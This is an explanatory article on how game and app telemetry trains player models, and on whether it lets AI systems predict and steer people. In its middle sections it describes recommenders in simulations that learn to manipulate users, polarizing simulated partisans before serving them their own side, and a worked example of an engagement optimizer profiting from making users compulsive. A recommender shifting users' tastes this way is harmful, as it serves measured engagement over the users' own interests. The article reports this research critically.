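# Game and app telemetry as training data for predicting and steering human behavior

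## From recorded play to a model of the player

Telemetry is the record of a user's actions that a game or app automatically sends to the company that runs it. A mobile game may log every launch, level, purchase and exit. A video feed logs what each person watches and how long they stay before swiping. Companies use these records to find bugs and badly designed levels. They also train models on them to estimate what a user will do next and to choose which level, price, video or notification that user gets.

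Views differ on whether such records let AI systems predict and influence people unusually well. Some think they do, because second-by-second behavior from millions of people provides knowledge that no survey or library of text can. Skeptics reply that people are hard to predict from their past behavior and even harder to influence. Others accept that the influence is real but attribute it to the product's design, which works even on users the company knows nothing about. Experiments can settle much of this if they measure the right thing, and much confusion comes from treating an accurate prediction as a way to control behavior.

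### What games and apps record

Telemetry consists of events, which are short messages that the software writes when something happens, each with a name, a time, a user number and a few details. Unity's *What do I need to track in my game?*, a guide for developers who use Unity's game engine, lists the events that its analytics kit collects automatically, including new installations, the start and end of each session and the opening of a push notification. The kit also collects purchases automatically if the game uses Unity's own payment tool. Developers add anything else they want to track, such as when a player joins a guild (a standing team of players) or sends a message in its chat, or how many times a player saw an offer before buying. Some games record finer detail, such as button presses or the path a character takes through a room. One user's events, in order of time, make up an event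 log.

Surveys record what people are willing and able to report when asked, which can include their reasons and feelings. Logs lack those reasons and feelings, but they cover every session, whether or not the user is thinking about the logging. People write text to be understood, so a forum post about a game often includes its own explanation, and anyone who can collect the post can train a language model on it. Logs mostly stay with the company that made them, and the meaning of a logged event depends on the game or app that recorded it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that reusing a player model in a second game requires an account of which events in the two games correspond.

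Another difference matters more for influencing people, which is that the company that keeps the log also decides what the user sees. The log can therefore record both an offer and a particular person's response to it, whereas web pages seldom pair a deliberate action with an identifiable person's reaction. Microsoft's *Data analytics*, the documentation for its PlayFab game service, describes event collection, player segments and experiments as parts of one product.

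### From device to database

Meta's *Build Faster, Earn More*, another guide for developers, divides the process into three stages: generating events, organizing them for querying, and modeling them. For example, an invented player named Mira installs a fantasy game on a Monday evening. By bedtime her log has five events, named here as in Unity's guide.

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 19:02:10 | newPlayer | first launch on this phone |
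| 19:02:11 | gameStarted | session 1 |
| 19:24:40 | transaction | starter pack, $2.99 |
| 19:31:05 | guildJoined | guild with 24 members |
| 19:48:30 | gameEnded | session 1 |

According to Unity's *SDK behaviour*, the software on the phone holds events in memory and uploads them in batches every 60 seconds. If Mira has no connection when she closes the game, the software saves up to 5 megabytes of events to disk and tries again next session. Other games accept some loss. *Game Data Mining* (Drachen, Thurau and colleagues, 2013) describes a "fire and forget" method, in which the game deletes its oldest unsent data when the queue is full. That suits a stream of character positions, where a few gaps do no harm. For purchases, a developer would want the slower method, which keeps every event until the server confirms receipt.

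AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a standard design for the server side. An interface authenticates the sender and passes the events on. An optional branch processes them as they arrive, which a game needs if it is to react while Mira is still playing. Another branch writes them in batches to a data lake, a large store of files that analysts can query later. Whether to process events in real time depends partly on cost. Microsoft's *Telemetry* recommends a cheaper route without real-time processing for data that needs no immediate reaction, and gives user behavior as an example.

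Analysts then clean the data, removing duplicates and repairing or discarding records with missing times. Drachen and colleagues describe preparation as typically the most time-consuming phase. Analysts may also remove names and keep only user numbers. This protects Mira less than it seems to, because someone could in principle still re-identify her by recognizing her pattern of behavior in the nameless data.

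### From a log to a probability

The older way to use Mira's log is to turn it into counts chosen by hand by an analyst: one session, 46 minutes, one purchase, $2.99 spent, one guild. In *Game Analytics*, Drachen, Seif El-Nasr and Canossa (2013) call such numbers features or variables. Their example is a player's hits and misses in the shooter *Quake*, from which an analyst can calculate a ratio for each map.

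Counts discard the order of events, so Mira's don't show whether she bought the starter pack before or after she joined the guild. A newer method keeps the order by replacing each event with a token, a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and adding tokens for the time between events. Her evening becomes: new player, session start, gap of 10 to 30 minutes, small purchase, gap of 5 to 10 minutes, guild joined, gap of 10 to 30 minutes, session end. People still have to choose whether a token stands for a button press, a purchase or the summary of a whole session. Luo and colleagues explain that this choice determines whether a model learns motor patterns, strategic routines or general levels of activity.

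Either form can feed a player model, a statistical model that estimates a player's traits, state or next actions from recorded play. Suppose the company wants the probability that Mira returns tomorrow. A simple model with invented weights might compute a score z from her counts:

z = −1.2 + 0.01 × minutes played + 0.5 (if she bought something) + 0.7 (if she joined a guild)

Mira's score is −1.2 + 0.46 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.46. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any score z into a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.61. If the model is well calibrated, about 61 of every 100 players with her score will come back on Tuesday. The same calculation can predict the opposite outcome, churn, in which a user leaves for good or for a set number of days.

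The weights come from supervised training. Analysts gather the logs of past players whose outcomes they already know, and a program adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities fit those outcomes as closely as it can. Next-event prediction needs no separate list of outcomes, because the program hides the next token for the model to predict and the log contains the correct answer. A behavioral foundation model is a large model that its developers pretrain on many users' event sequences, often with next-event prediction, and then reuse for several prediction tasks.

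A model can look accurate because it has memorized the players in its training data, so analysts hold some players out and test on them. Luo and colleagues distinguish this from testing on later games by players who were in the training data. The first test shows whether the model works for new players from the same population, and the second shows whether a personal profile stays useful over time. A single accuracy figure can leave it unclear which of these a developer has shown.

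### The *Tomb Raider* study

*Predicting Player Behavior in Tomb Raider*, an early study by Mahlmann, Drachen and colleagues (2010), tested how well a few features could predict the last level a player would complete. It used records from *Tomb Raider: Underworld*, an adventure game with seven main levels whose publisher held data on more than 1.5 million players. The team sampled 10,000 players who had finished level 1 and had 6,430 left after cleaning the data.

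With data from level 1 alone, the best models were right a little over 48 percent of the time. Their inputs were the time spent in each of 19 places, plus 11 other measures such as deaths, rewards collected and requests for help. Guessing the most common outcome for every player would have scored 39.8 percent. With level 2 added, accuracy rose to about 77 percent, against a baseline that the paper gives as 45.3 percent in its table and 50 percent in its text. The increase somewhat overstates the value of the extra data, because anyone who quit before finishing level 2 was no longer in the sample, and level 1 was a kind of training level with less variety.

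One decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions, used only the number of rewards a player had collected on level 2 and the time the player had spent in one room, the Flush Tunnel. It was right 76.7 percent of the time, less than a percentage point below the best model with all 55 features, because most of the features contained overlapping information. Other outcomes were harder to predict. Among the 1,732 people who finished the game, the best forecast of total playing time still had errors 82 percent as large as those from guessing the average.

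Mahlmann and colleagues thought such predictors might be used to change the game during play "so as to keep the player playing". They did not try this, and they could not have determined from their data whether it would work.

### Why an action does not give its motive

Long stays in one room may mean that a player is frustrated, as the *Tomb Raider* researchers suspected, or that she likes the view. Repeated failure can likewise mean that a player is fed up or that she has chosen a hard optional fight and intends to win it, according to Voitovich (2026) in *Integrating Telemetry with Player Motivation Models*. *Player Modeling*, by Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues, notes that someone who barely touches the controls might be captivated, or bored and busy with something else. The last line of Mira's log is also ambiguous, because Unity's software sends gameEnded both when a player exits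 and when it detects no activity.

More data of the same kind does not necessarily solve the problem. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which behavioral features predicted how well players matched the researchers' categories of play style, but not how players described their own style. Logging context, such as whether a fight was optional, helps, as does giving players a short questionnaire during testing.

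A model can often predict behavior without information about motives. If players who stay longer in the Flush Tunnel tend to quit, the model can use that pattern without explaining it. Motives matter more when the goal is to change behavior, because an easier level could keep a frustrated player from quitting but bore a persistent one. The gap between behavior and motives also affects what companies optimize. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as time spent, sessions or days returned, and a person can return every day to something they do not enjoy.

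### Prediction and uplift

Steering means choosing what a person sees or is offered in order to change what they do. Mira's model doesn't show how much pushing new players into guilds would raise their return rate. It puts her chance of returning at 61 percent with the guild included in the calculation and 44 percent without it, but that 17-point gap may not all come from the guild. Mira chose to join, and people who join guilds are probably keener to begin with. Unity's guide suggests comparing players in guilds with players outside them and calls such comparisons experiments. But nobody assigned the players to a group, so the difference between the groups reflects both the effect of guilds and the kind of person who joins one.

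To steer behavior, a company needs to know the uplift, which is the difference between what people do after an intervention and what the same people would have done without it. Suppose a model flags 1,000 players as likely to leave, and 700 of them would leave without any intervention. If the company gives all 1,000 a gift and 680 leave, the uplift is 70 percent minus 68 percent, or two percentage points. A more accurate model might find 1,000 players who would all leave, but the gift might still keep only 20 of them, so accuracy in predicting who will leave doesn't show whether the company can change the outcome.

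Uplift is also harder to measure than accuracy, because no one can observe Mira both with the gift and without it. *Multi-Treatment Multi-Task Uplift Modeling for Enhancing User Growth* (Wei, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats this difficulty as central in its work on bonuses in games run by the Chinese company Tencent. The usual remedy is an A/B test, which shows users different versions at random and compares what they do. Random assignment makes the groups similar in everything except the version, but the remaining chance differences are considerable. If the 1,000 flagged players are split into halves, the expected result is 350 departures in one half and 340 in the other, a gap that luck alone often produces. By the standard formula, a company needs about 8,400 players in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points.

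Runge (2025), in *Experimentation in Gaming*, advises studios to use such tests to check estimates drawn from ordinary records, which he says are much more likely to be wrong. He adds that players may object to some experiments, such as those on prices or matchmaking, because the variations look unfair.

Experiments outside games show that predicted behavior can be a poor guide to uplift. *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* reports a field experiment in which a service firm encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10 percent of the customers who got the advice left, compared with 6 percent of those who did not. The campaign seems to have reduced customers' inertia and reminded them of their past usage. *Segment Discovery* (2024) describes a randomized test of retention messages in which customers with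 a high predicted chance of staying showed almost no uplift, because they would have stayed anyway. In *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), customers with very low predicted retention reacted negatively to the messages. The two papers use the same cut-off score and may describe the same experiment, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence. Eva Ascarza's 2018 article on the problem, subtitled "Targeting High-Risk Customers Might be Ineffective", later won a prize for long-term contribution to marketing, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*.

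Steering can still work, but a company has to learn from the results of its own interventions. Reinforcement learning automates this. The system chooses an action, such as an offer or a video, receives a score called the reward, and by trial and error shifts toward actions that raise the total score over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action based on what it has observed. Developers who do not want to practice on customers can first train the system on a simulated user, a model that stands in for a person.

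People have to choose the reward that these systems learn to maximize. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a bandit used at the fantasy-sports app Dream11. A bandit is a simple relative of these systems that learns from one choice at a time. Dream11's developers defined the reward as a weighted sum, with a weight of 1.0 for revenue and 0.5 each for short-term engagement and long-term retention. They tested the system on 6 million users in February and March 2025 and began extending it to all users in May. Training on such a reward does nothing to protect what the sum leaves out, such as whether users were glad they had spent the money.

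### What "unusually strong" has to beat

A claim that a model is unusually powerful needs a comparison suited to the claim. For prediction, the simplest comparison is a model with a few variables. The two-question tree was hard to beat in *Tomb Raider*, and Luo and colleagues report that rules of thumb from a player's first sessions can compete with more elaborate forecasts of retention. A large model trained on complete logs deserves credit only for how much it improves on these simple methods.

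Another baseline, a general language model without the logs, tests whether the logs contain anything that a well-read stranger could not guess. The model might be given Mira's age, her country and the type of game she has installed, and it has been trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave in free games. If it predicts her return as well as a model trained on telemetry, the telemetry has added little. There is little evidence so far. Luo and colleagues describe a study in which three models that handle both images and text judged players' engagement from footage of nine first-person shooters. Without extra examples to draw on, the models were often no more accurate than always choosing the most common answer for each game. However, engagement in a video clip is a vaguer target than whether someone comes back tomorrow, and general models improve quickly enough that the comparison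 has to be run again with current ones.

The contribution of personal data to influence is the difference between the results of a design that uses it and those of the same design without it. Suppose 680 of 1,000 flagged players leave when the company sends them all the same gift, and 675 leave when it uses their logs to pick a gift for each. The gift then accounts for two percentage points and the personal choice of gift for half a point. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in Tencent's games, where offering any bonus could matter much more than choosing a particular one. Logs can still help a company decide who gets a bonus at all, and the researchers saw that very active players tended to keep playing regardless. But the result shows how easily the effect of an offer can be credited to the data. Dark patterns, which are designs that lead users into choices they did not intend or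 would not make if well informed, are the extreme case because a trick such as a hidden cancel button works even on people whose history the company has never seen.

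## The case that behavioral logs give unusual power over people

Some argue that logs give companies far more influence than design alone, for two reasons. First, companies that earn money by predicting behavior have a reason to shape it. Second, software that learns from the results of its own choices can learn how to shape people's behavior, even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

### From prediction to intervention

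Shoshana Zuboff's *The age of surveillance capitalism* (2019) is the best-known statement of the economic idea. Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that companies now treat private experience as free raw material for data. They use some of the data to improve their services. She calls the rest behavioral surplus, which companies turn into "prediction products", estimates of what people will do "now, soon, and later". They sell these estimates to other businesses, such as advertisers, that want to bet on that behavior.

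By this definition, a studio uses the surplus when it estimates from Mira's log, for an advertiser, how likely she is to buy running shoes, but not when it uses the log to fix a broken level.

In *New Labor Forum*, Zuboff (2019) traces the practice to Google, which had collected search logs as a by-product and began using them around 2001 to match advertisements to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million that year to $3.2 billion in 2004. Competition then pushed companies to gather more data, because predictions improve with volume, and later more varied data, from voices, faces and movements as well as clicks. Finally, they learned that they could make their forecasts most reliable by steering people toward the predicted outcome. Zuboff calls these methods economies of action. Her main example from games is *Pokémon Go*, which she describes as herding players toward businesses that paid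 for the visits.

On this account, people lose more than privacy. In the Harvard Gazette interview *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff spoke of a "right to the future tense", meaning a person's ability to imagine a future and act to bring it about. If a company has already arranged the likely outcome, the person's own plan matters less.

Her account also contains a reply to the objection that logs do not reveal motives. The power she describes is "radically indifferent to our meanings and motives". A company that can try many variations and keep the ones that work doesn't need to know why Mira lingers in a room.

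Zuboff gives better evidence of what companies want than of what they achieve. She quotes a drugstore chain's chief data scientist, who said that even if the technology moves only five percent of people, those people have done something they otherwise would not have done. That is a large claim about uplift, but the quotation comes without a comparison group. She also quotes a software developer who talked of learning to write the music and then letting "the music make them dance". People who sell or build such systems have reason to talk this way. Google's revenue is firmer evidence, but it shows that advertisers paid for better-matched advertisements, which Google can provide merely by finding people who were going to buy anyway.

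### Why games might expose more than other apps

In *Surveilling the Gamers* (2023), Jacob Leon Kröger and co-authors extend the privacy worry to games. They argue that data from modern games can point to a player's identity, age, emotions, skills, interests, spending habits and personality, and that most players do not notice. Verma, Dal Pont and Nielsen list the paper among the seminal works on the subject.

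Games probably differ from other apps in this respect. A shop's website mostly records choices among goods, while a game can record how someone reacts to danger, loss, delay, temptation and strangers, sometimes all in one evening. The company also designs the situations, so it can give a million people the same hard fight and see who quits, who pays and who tries again. This resembles a psychological test more than a passive record of behavior, and few players are on their guard while making these choices.

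Some games and consoles also collect data from cameras and microphones. Verma and colleagues cite a privacy notice for Roblox's facial animation and a Microsoft privacy statement covering "voice clips", which may include background sounds.

A detailed record can still omit what matters most for the player's welfare. In *Data-Driven Game Development*, Seif El-Nasr and Kleinman (2020) draw on earlier work by Mikkelsen and colleagues to point out that models that encourage spending usually have no information about whether the player can afford it. A system might therefore push an offer on someone in debt just as it would on someone rich. This danger differs from the one in Zuboff's account because it comes from ignorance of the person. Seif El-Nasr and Kleinman also warn that play depends heavily on the situation and that players change their goals and strategies as they play, so a log is a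 less reliable guide to character than its level of detail suggests.

### Models that imitate one person

Most player models produce a number, such as the chance that Mira returns tomorrow. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) describes models that learn from one person's data and then produce that person's likely behavior in new situations, so that others can interact with the model. The paper distinguishes these from the user models in recommender systems, which choose what a feed or shop displays, because those user models have the narrower task of predicting which items someone will like.

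The first convincing cases came from games. A chess program can record every move without error, and the rules limit what a player can do next, so researchers have trained models to play like particular people from a fairly small number of their games. An opponent could prepare for a match by trying a move against such a model, seeing its reply, then taking the move back and trying another. She could also run a superhuman chess program against the model to find weaknesses that no human would think to look for.

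McIlroy-Young and colleagues worry about the same kind of rehearsal outside chess. A job candidate could practice on a model of the interviewer and learn which stories and tone win approval. People seldom get to repeat a conversation, and anyone who probes another person also reveals something about themselves. Rehearsing on a model removes both limits, and the person it imitates may never learn that it happened. The researchers think this raises a question of consent even if all the training data were public.

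The equivalent for a game company would be to try 500 offers on an imitation of Mira overnight and show her only the most successful one in the morning. Success would depend on the imitation correctly predicting how Mira responds to offers she has never seen, and a model can copy her ordinary play very well without being able to do that. Even for chess, McIlroy-Young and colleagues called it an open question whether practicing against an imitation beats studying the opponent's old games.

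### How a system can gain by changing its users

The technical idea applies to any system that learns to maximize engagement over a long period, if what the system shows people can change their habits. It does not require imitating anyone or intending to manipulate people.

Take a calm user who spends one hour a day in an app. Each day the system can leave her alone or push compulsive content. She finds the pushed content a little annoying, so on those days she stays only 0.8 hours. But each day of pushing also has a 10 percent chance of turning her permanently into someone who spends two hours a day. (All these numbers are invented.)

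Long-horizon systems normally use a discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts. With a factor of 0.95, an hour tomorrow is worth 0.95 of an hour today, an hour the day after is worth 0.95², and so on. One hour a day forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 hours today, and two hours a day is worth 40.

Let V be the value of pushing every day until the user changes. Today brings 0.8 hours. Tomorrow the system has either a two-hour user, worth 40, or the same calm user as before, worth V again:

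V = 0.8 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × V)

Moving the V terms to one side gives 0.145 × V = 4.6, so V is about 31.7. Since this is more than 20, a system that has learned these values will push. A system that counts only today's hours never pushes, because 0.8 is less than 1. Both systems are rewarded for measured time, whether or not the user wanted to become a two-hour user.

Pushing compulsive content remains the better strategy even at much lower odds, as long as the daily chance of changing the user is above roughly 1 percent. A small team watching a few hundred people could easily miss an effect that rare. At that rate, a company with a million users that tries the content on 5 percent of them each day would change about 500 people daily, and its logs would record what happened to them afterward. Probably the best argument for the importance of telemetry at scale is that it lets a system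 detect weak influences that no individual designer would notice.

Knowing the individual user also adds value, though less in this example. Suppose half of all users can never be changed. Pushing them forever is worth only 16, so a system that pushes everyone averages about 23.9 per user, compared with 20 if it leaves everyone alone. If the logs showed exactly which users to push, the average would rise by another 2, to about 25.9.

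### What happened in simulation

Researchers have tested versions of this argument on simulated users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a recommender scored only on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience to be easier to predict. The second route is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's own behavior changes the data it later receives.

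The team wanted to know when a learning system would take that route if its designers meant it to consider only the present. In one small test, an action lowered the score for the current round by half a point and raised the score for the next by a full point. A learner that counts only the current round should avoid the action, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With this change, learners often took the action. Those that had taken it earlier were receiving the extra point when the procedure compared scores, so it tended to copy them. Another simple method, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, kept choosing the action in three of five runs even without population-based training.

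In a simplified simulation of a news service, the same competitive training produced more accurate recommenders, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more, and changed who used the service faster. This resembles Zuboff's account of prediction turning into intervention, though the simulation involved no commercial motive. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Krueger and colleagues also designed the simulation so that recommending an article always raised interest in its topic. They showed that a training method can increase such shifts, but did not show that real readers would change in this way.

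*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines precisely what it means for a recommender to manipulate people. A system exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected users' interests. This excludes a feed that changes someone by accident while serving what she already likes.

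The simulated recommender used Q-learning to make 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. It could not observe the users' opinions directly. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. Under a rule loosely based on field research into political polarization, partisan users became more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing an opposing source.

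With a left-wing user, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session trying centrist and left-wing articles, apparently to identify her politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often than she would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's opinions did not respond in the same way, and the system served centrist articles. The pattern also appeared with simulated users who were not part of the training.

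A cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward as the manipulative one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept arriving at the harmful policy when a less harmful one would have earned nearly as much. The similar rewards also mean that manipulation gained the system very little, so a company that knew about both policies could choose the crude one with little difference in clicks.

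Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found a larger gain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They compared a myopic recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. They also scored each recommender's choices by the tastes users had before it influenced them.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' starting tastes |
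|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, trained only on a model learned from logs | 6.40 | −1.24 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but what it delivered was worth roughly nothing by the users' original standards. It had changed their tastes so that they chose less randomly and were easier to satisfy. The myopic recommender changed their tastes in the same direction, but by less.

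The third row is the most relevant to telemetry. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on records of past recommendations and choices, without access to the rules that governed how the users' tastes changed. A recommender trained only on this model still beat the myopic one on the original simulated users. So, at least in a simple simulated world, a log can contain enough information for a system to learn to influence users before interacting with them. The researchers' purpose was protective. A company could use the same kind of model to see how a new recommender would change people before releasing it, and add a penalty, as in the last row. The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30 percent, a loss few companies would accept willingly.

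### What the argument assumes

The easiest assumption to accept is that these systems can optimize over a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe YouTube and Meta as leaders in applying reinforcement learning to recommendation, and Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook had already begun to build such systems into its platform. Tests by Krueger and colleagues also showed that making a system optimize only for immediate rewards is not a complete safeguard. A studio that runs five versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the best retention is manually doing something close to population-based training. If one version wins because it has made people more compulsive, the studio will select it even if nobody planned that effect.

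The system also has to explore enough. In the worked example, it has to push some users on days when pushing looks like a mistake, then link the extra hours they spend, perhaps weeks later, to that push. A system that always takes the option with the best record so far may never learn that pushing increases those hours. One trained on old logs has the same problem if users weren't shown compulsive content while the company was collecting the logs.

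The argument depends mostly on the assumption, built into all three simulations, that users can be moved in a direction that benefits the system. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have that property. Real people can also delete the app, which the worked example left out. The system loses 20 when a user quits, exactly what it gains when a calm user becomes a two-hour user. Pushing a user therefore benefits the system only if the daily chance of changing her exceeds the daily chance of driving her away by about one percentage point. If those chances are 10 percent and 1 percent, the system gains substantially. If they are 2 percent and 1 percent, it loses slightly.

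Simulations cannot supply those rates. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Higher engagement under a long-horizon recommender would not establish manipulation, because a recommender can also raise engagement by getting better at finding what people already like. A better test would be to randomly assign users to a long-horizon or a myopic recommender for several months, then give everyone the same feed. If the long-horizon recommender had changed people rather than just served them better, the two groups should keep choosing differently instead of soon behaving alike.

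## The case that people stay hard to predict and hard to move

Skeptics doubt that long records of behavior give anyone much power over people. They argue that lives depend on events that no log records, and that companies exaggerate their ability to predict and persuade because they sell it. They add that an accurate forecast often only identifies what someone was about to do anyway. Much of the best evidence comes from attempts to predict far more important things than whether Mira opens a game tomorrow.

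### Why accuracy might have a ceiling

Narayanan and Salganik (2020) asked in *Limits to prediction*, notes for a Princeton course, whether forecasts would keep improving with more data and computing power. They suggested several reasons why forecasts might not. Accidents, lottery wins and other shocks can change a life without warning. Some causes never enter the data, such as how quickly a particular landlord evicts tenants. Success can lead to more success, so a nearly random early difference between two books may decide which one sells. Behavior also changes over time, so a model trained on last year's records may fail this year. Narayanan later developed the case with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which is especially critical of software said to predict individuals' futures.

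Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, make part of this argument exact by dividing a forecast's average squared error in two:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose data are identical. If two players have the same log and only one returns tomorrow, no model can predict which one from the log alone. Learning error is the gap between a model's estimate and the true average for such identical people. Adding people to the training data reduces learning error but doesn't change irreducible error. Adding facts about each person reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations grows so fast that 34 yes-or-no facts have more combinations than there are people alive.

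"Irreducible" here means irreducible with these particular facts, so the formula does not show how high the ceiling is or how much a richer record would raise it.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used a contest to test how well life outcomes can be predicted. The data came from a study of thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents, teachers and eventually the children, and had visited the families' homes. Contestants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main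 caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Contestants could see these outcomes for half the families, and the organizers scored the predictions on families from the other half.

The score, R², compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors ÷ squared errors from guessing the average)

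A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best scores among the 160 teams with valid entries were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. The best scores for the other four outcomes were between 0.03 and 0.06. A score of 0.19 shrinks the typical error by only 10 percent (the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9).

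The organizers also built a benchmark with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or a close proxy, measured when the child was 9. The best entries beat this benchmark only slightly, and many did worse. Better technique seemed unlikely to help much, because the teams used very different methods but made similar predictions, with large errors for the same families.

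Sara McLanahan, one of the organizers, told Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck matters a great deal or social scientists' theories lack important variables. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out which, and found both. One girl, Bella, did much worse at school than predicted after her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.

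No survey at age 9 could have captured either event, but a game company's log might well have shown Charles playing during school hours. Companies collect telemetry continuously, so it can record some changes that happen years after a survey.

### What longer records and newer models added

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the same study and tried to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. These results suggest that the original six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. Some outcomes were much more predictable, but usually for simple reasons. Household income reached an R² of 0.53, for example, but the single-variable model did equally well.

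A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used the health and work records of all six million people in Denmark. Their model, life2vec, represents each life as a sequence of tokens, like the one made from Mira's log. It predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years with a score of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was 11 percent better than the alternatives they tried, and they present it as evidence against the pessimism of the Fragile Families result. The improvement is real, but the predictions are still far from perfect.

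Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested the value of dataset size more directly in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In a contest with 147 researchers, teams predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used government registers and others used a much smaller survey.

| | Registers | Survey |
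|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes | about 6 million | 1,382 |
| New parents whom the best model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Predicted parents who did have a child | 55% | 91% |
| Combined score (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score, but after adjusting for this the model still did at least as well. Its main advantage was that the survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children. Those answers alone gave a score of 0.64. On the register data, a model based on life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, just below a conventional method built from decision trees. Training on more than about 100,000 people added little.

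The contest took place in 2024, and language models have improved since. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. It predicted the next recorded life event correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the best conventional model. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent. Some events are easy to predict, such as the end of military service, which almost always follows its start, but the improvement in timing is large.

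Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to luck. They simulated people whose intentions never changed, with only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception left to chance. A model given all other information would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey task. The best real model scored 0.76, so biological luck cannot account for the whole shortfall. Other kinds of luck, as well as imperfect data and methods, may explain the rest. The best models also scored about three times as high as a simple demographic model, a much larger margin than in the Fragile Families Challenge. These studies support low expectations for forecasts of individual lives but don't establish a fixed limit.

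Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues tested data closer to telemetry in *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics* (2021). They followed 521 students at a Danish technical university for two years, recorded their attendance, phone use in class and social contacts, and gave them personality questionnaires. A model using all this information predicted whether students' grades were low, middle or high with 43 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A model using only earlier grades and family background reached 58 percent, and adding the behavioral data did not improve it.

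This counts against claims that a game log will predict someone's grades or career better than ordinary records do, but much less against predictions about the game itself. Past grades predicted better because they measured the same thing as the outcome, and a game company has equivalent records of past playing and spending.

### Why the next click is easier

Lundberg and colleagues named two likely exceptions to their pessimism about prediction: outcomes that closely follow their own past values, and forecasts over a very short time, such as a day. Predictions from telemetry often meet both conditions.

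Forecasts of a player's behavior can lose accuracy quickly as they reach further ahead. In a simple model, 90 percent of a player's deviation from her average playing time carries over to the next day, and the rest of each day's change is random. The best possible forecast h days ahead then has an R² of 0.9^(2h), which is 0.81 for tomorrow, 0.23 for a week ahead and 0.002 for a month ahead. Real players have stable habits that slow this decline, but someone whose behavior is easy to predict a day ahead can still be nearly impossible to predict a month ahead.

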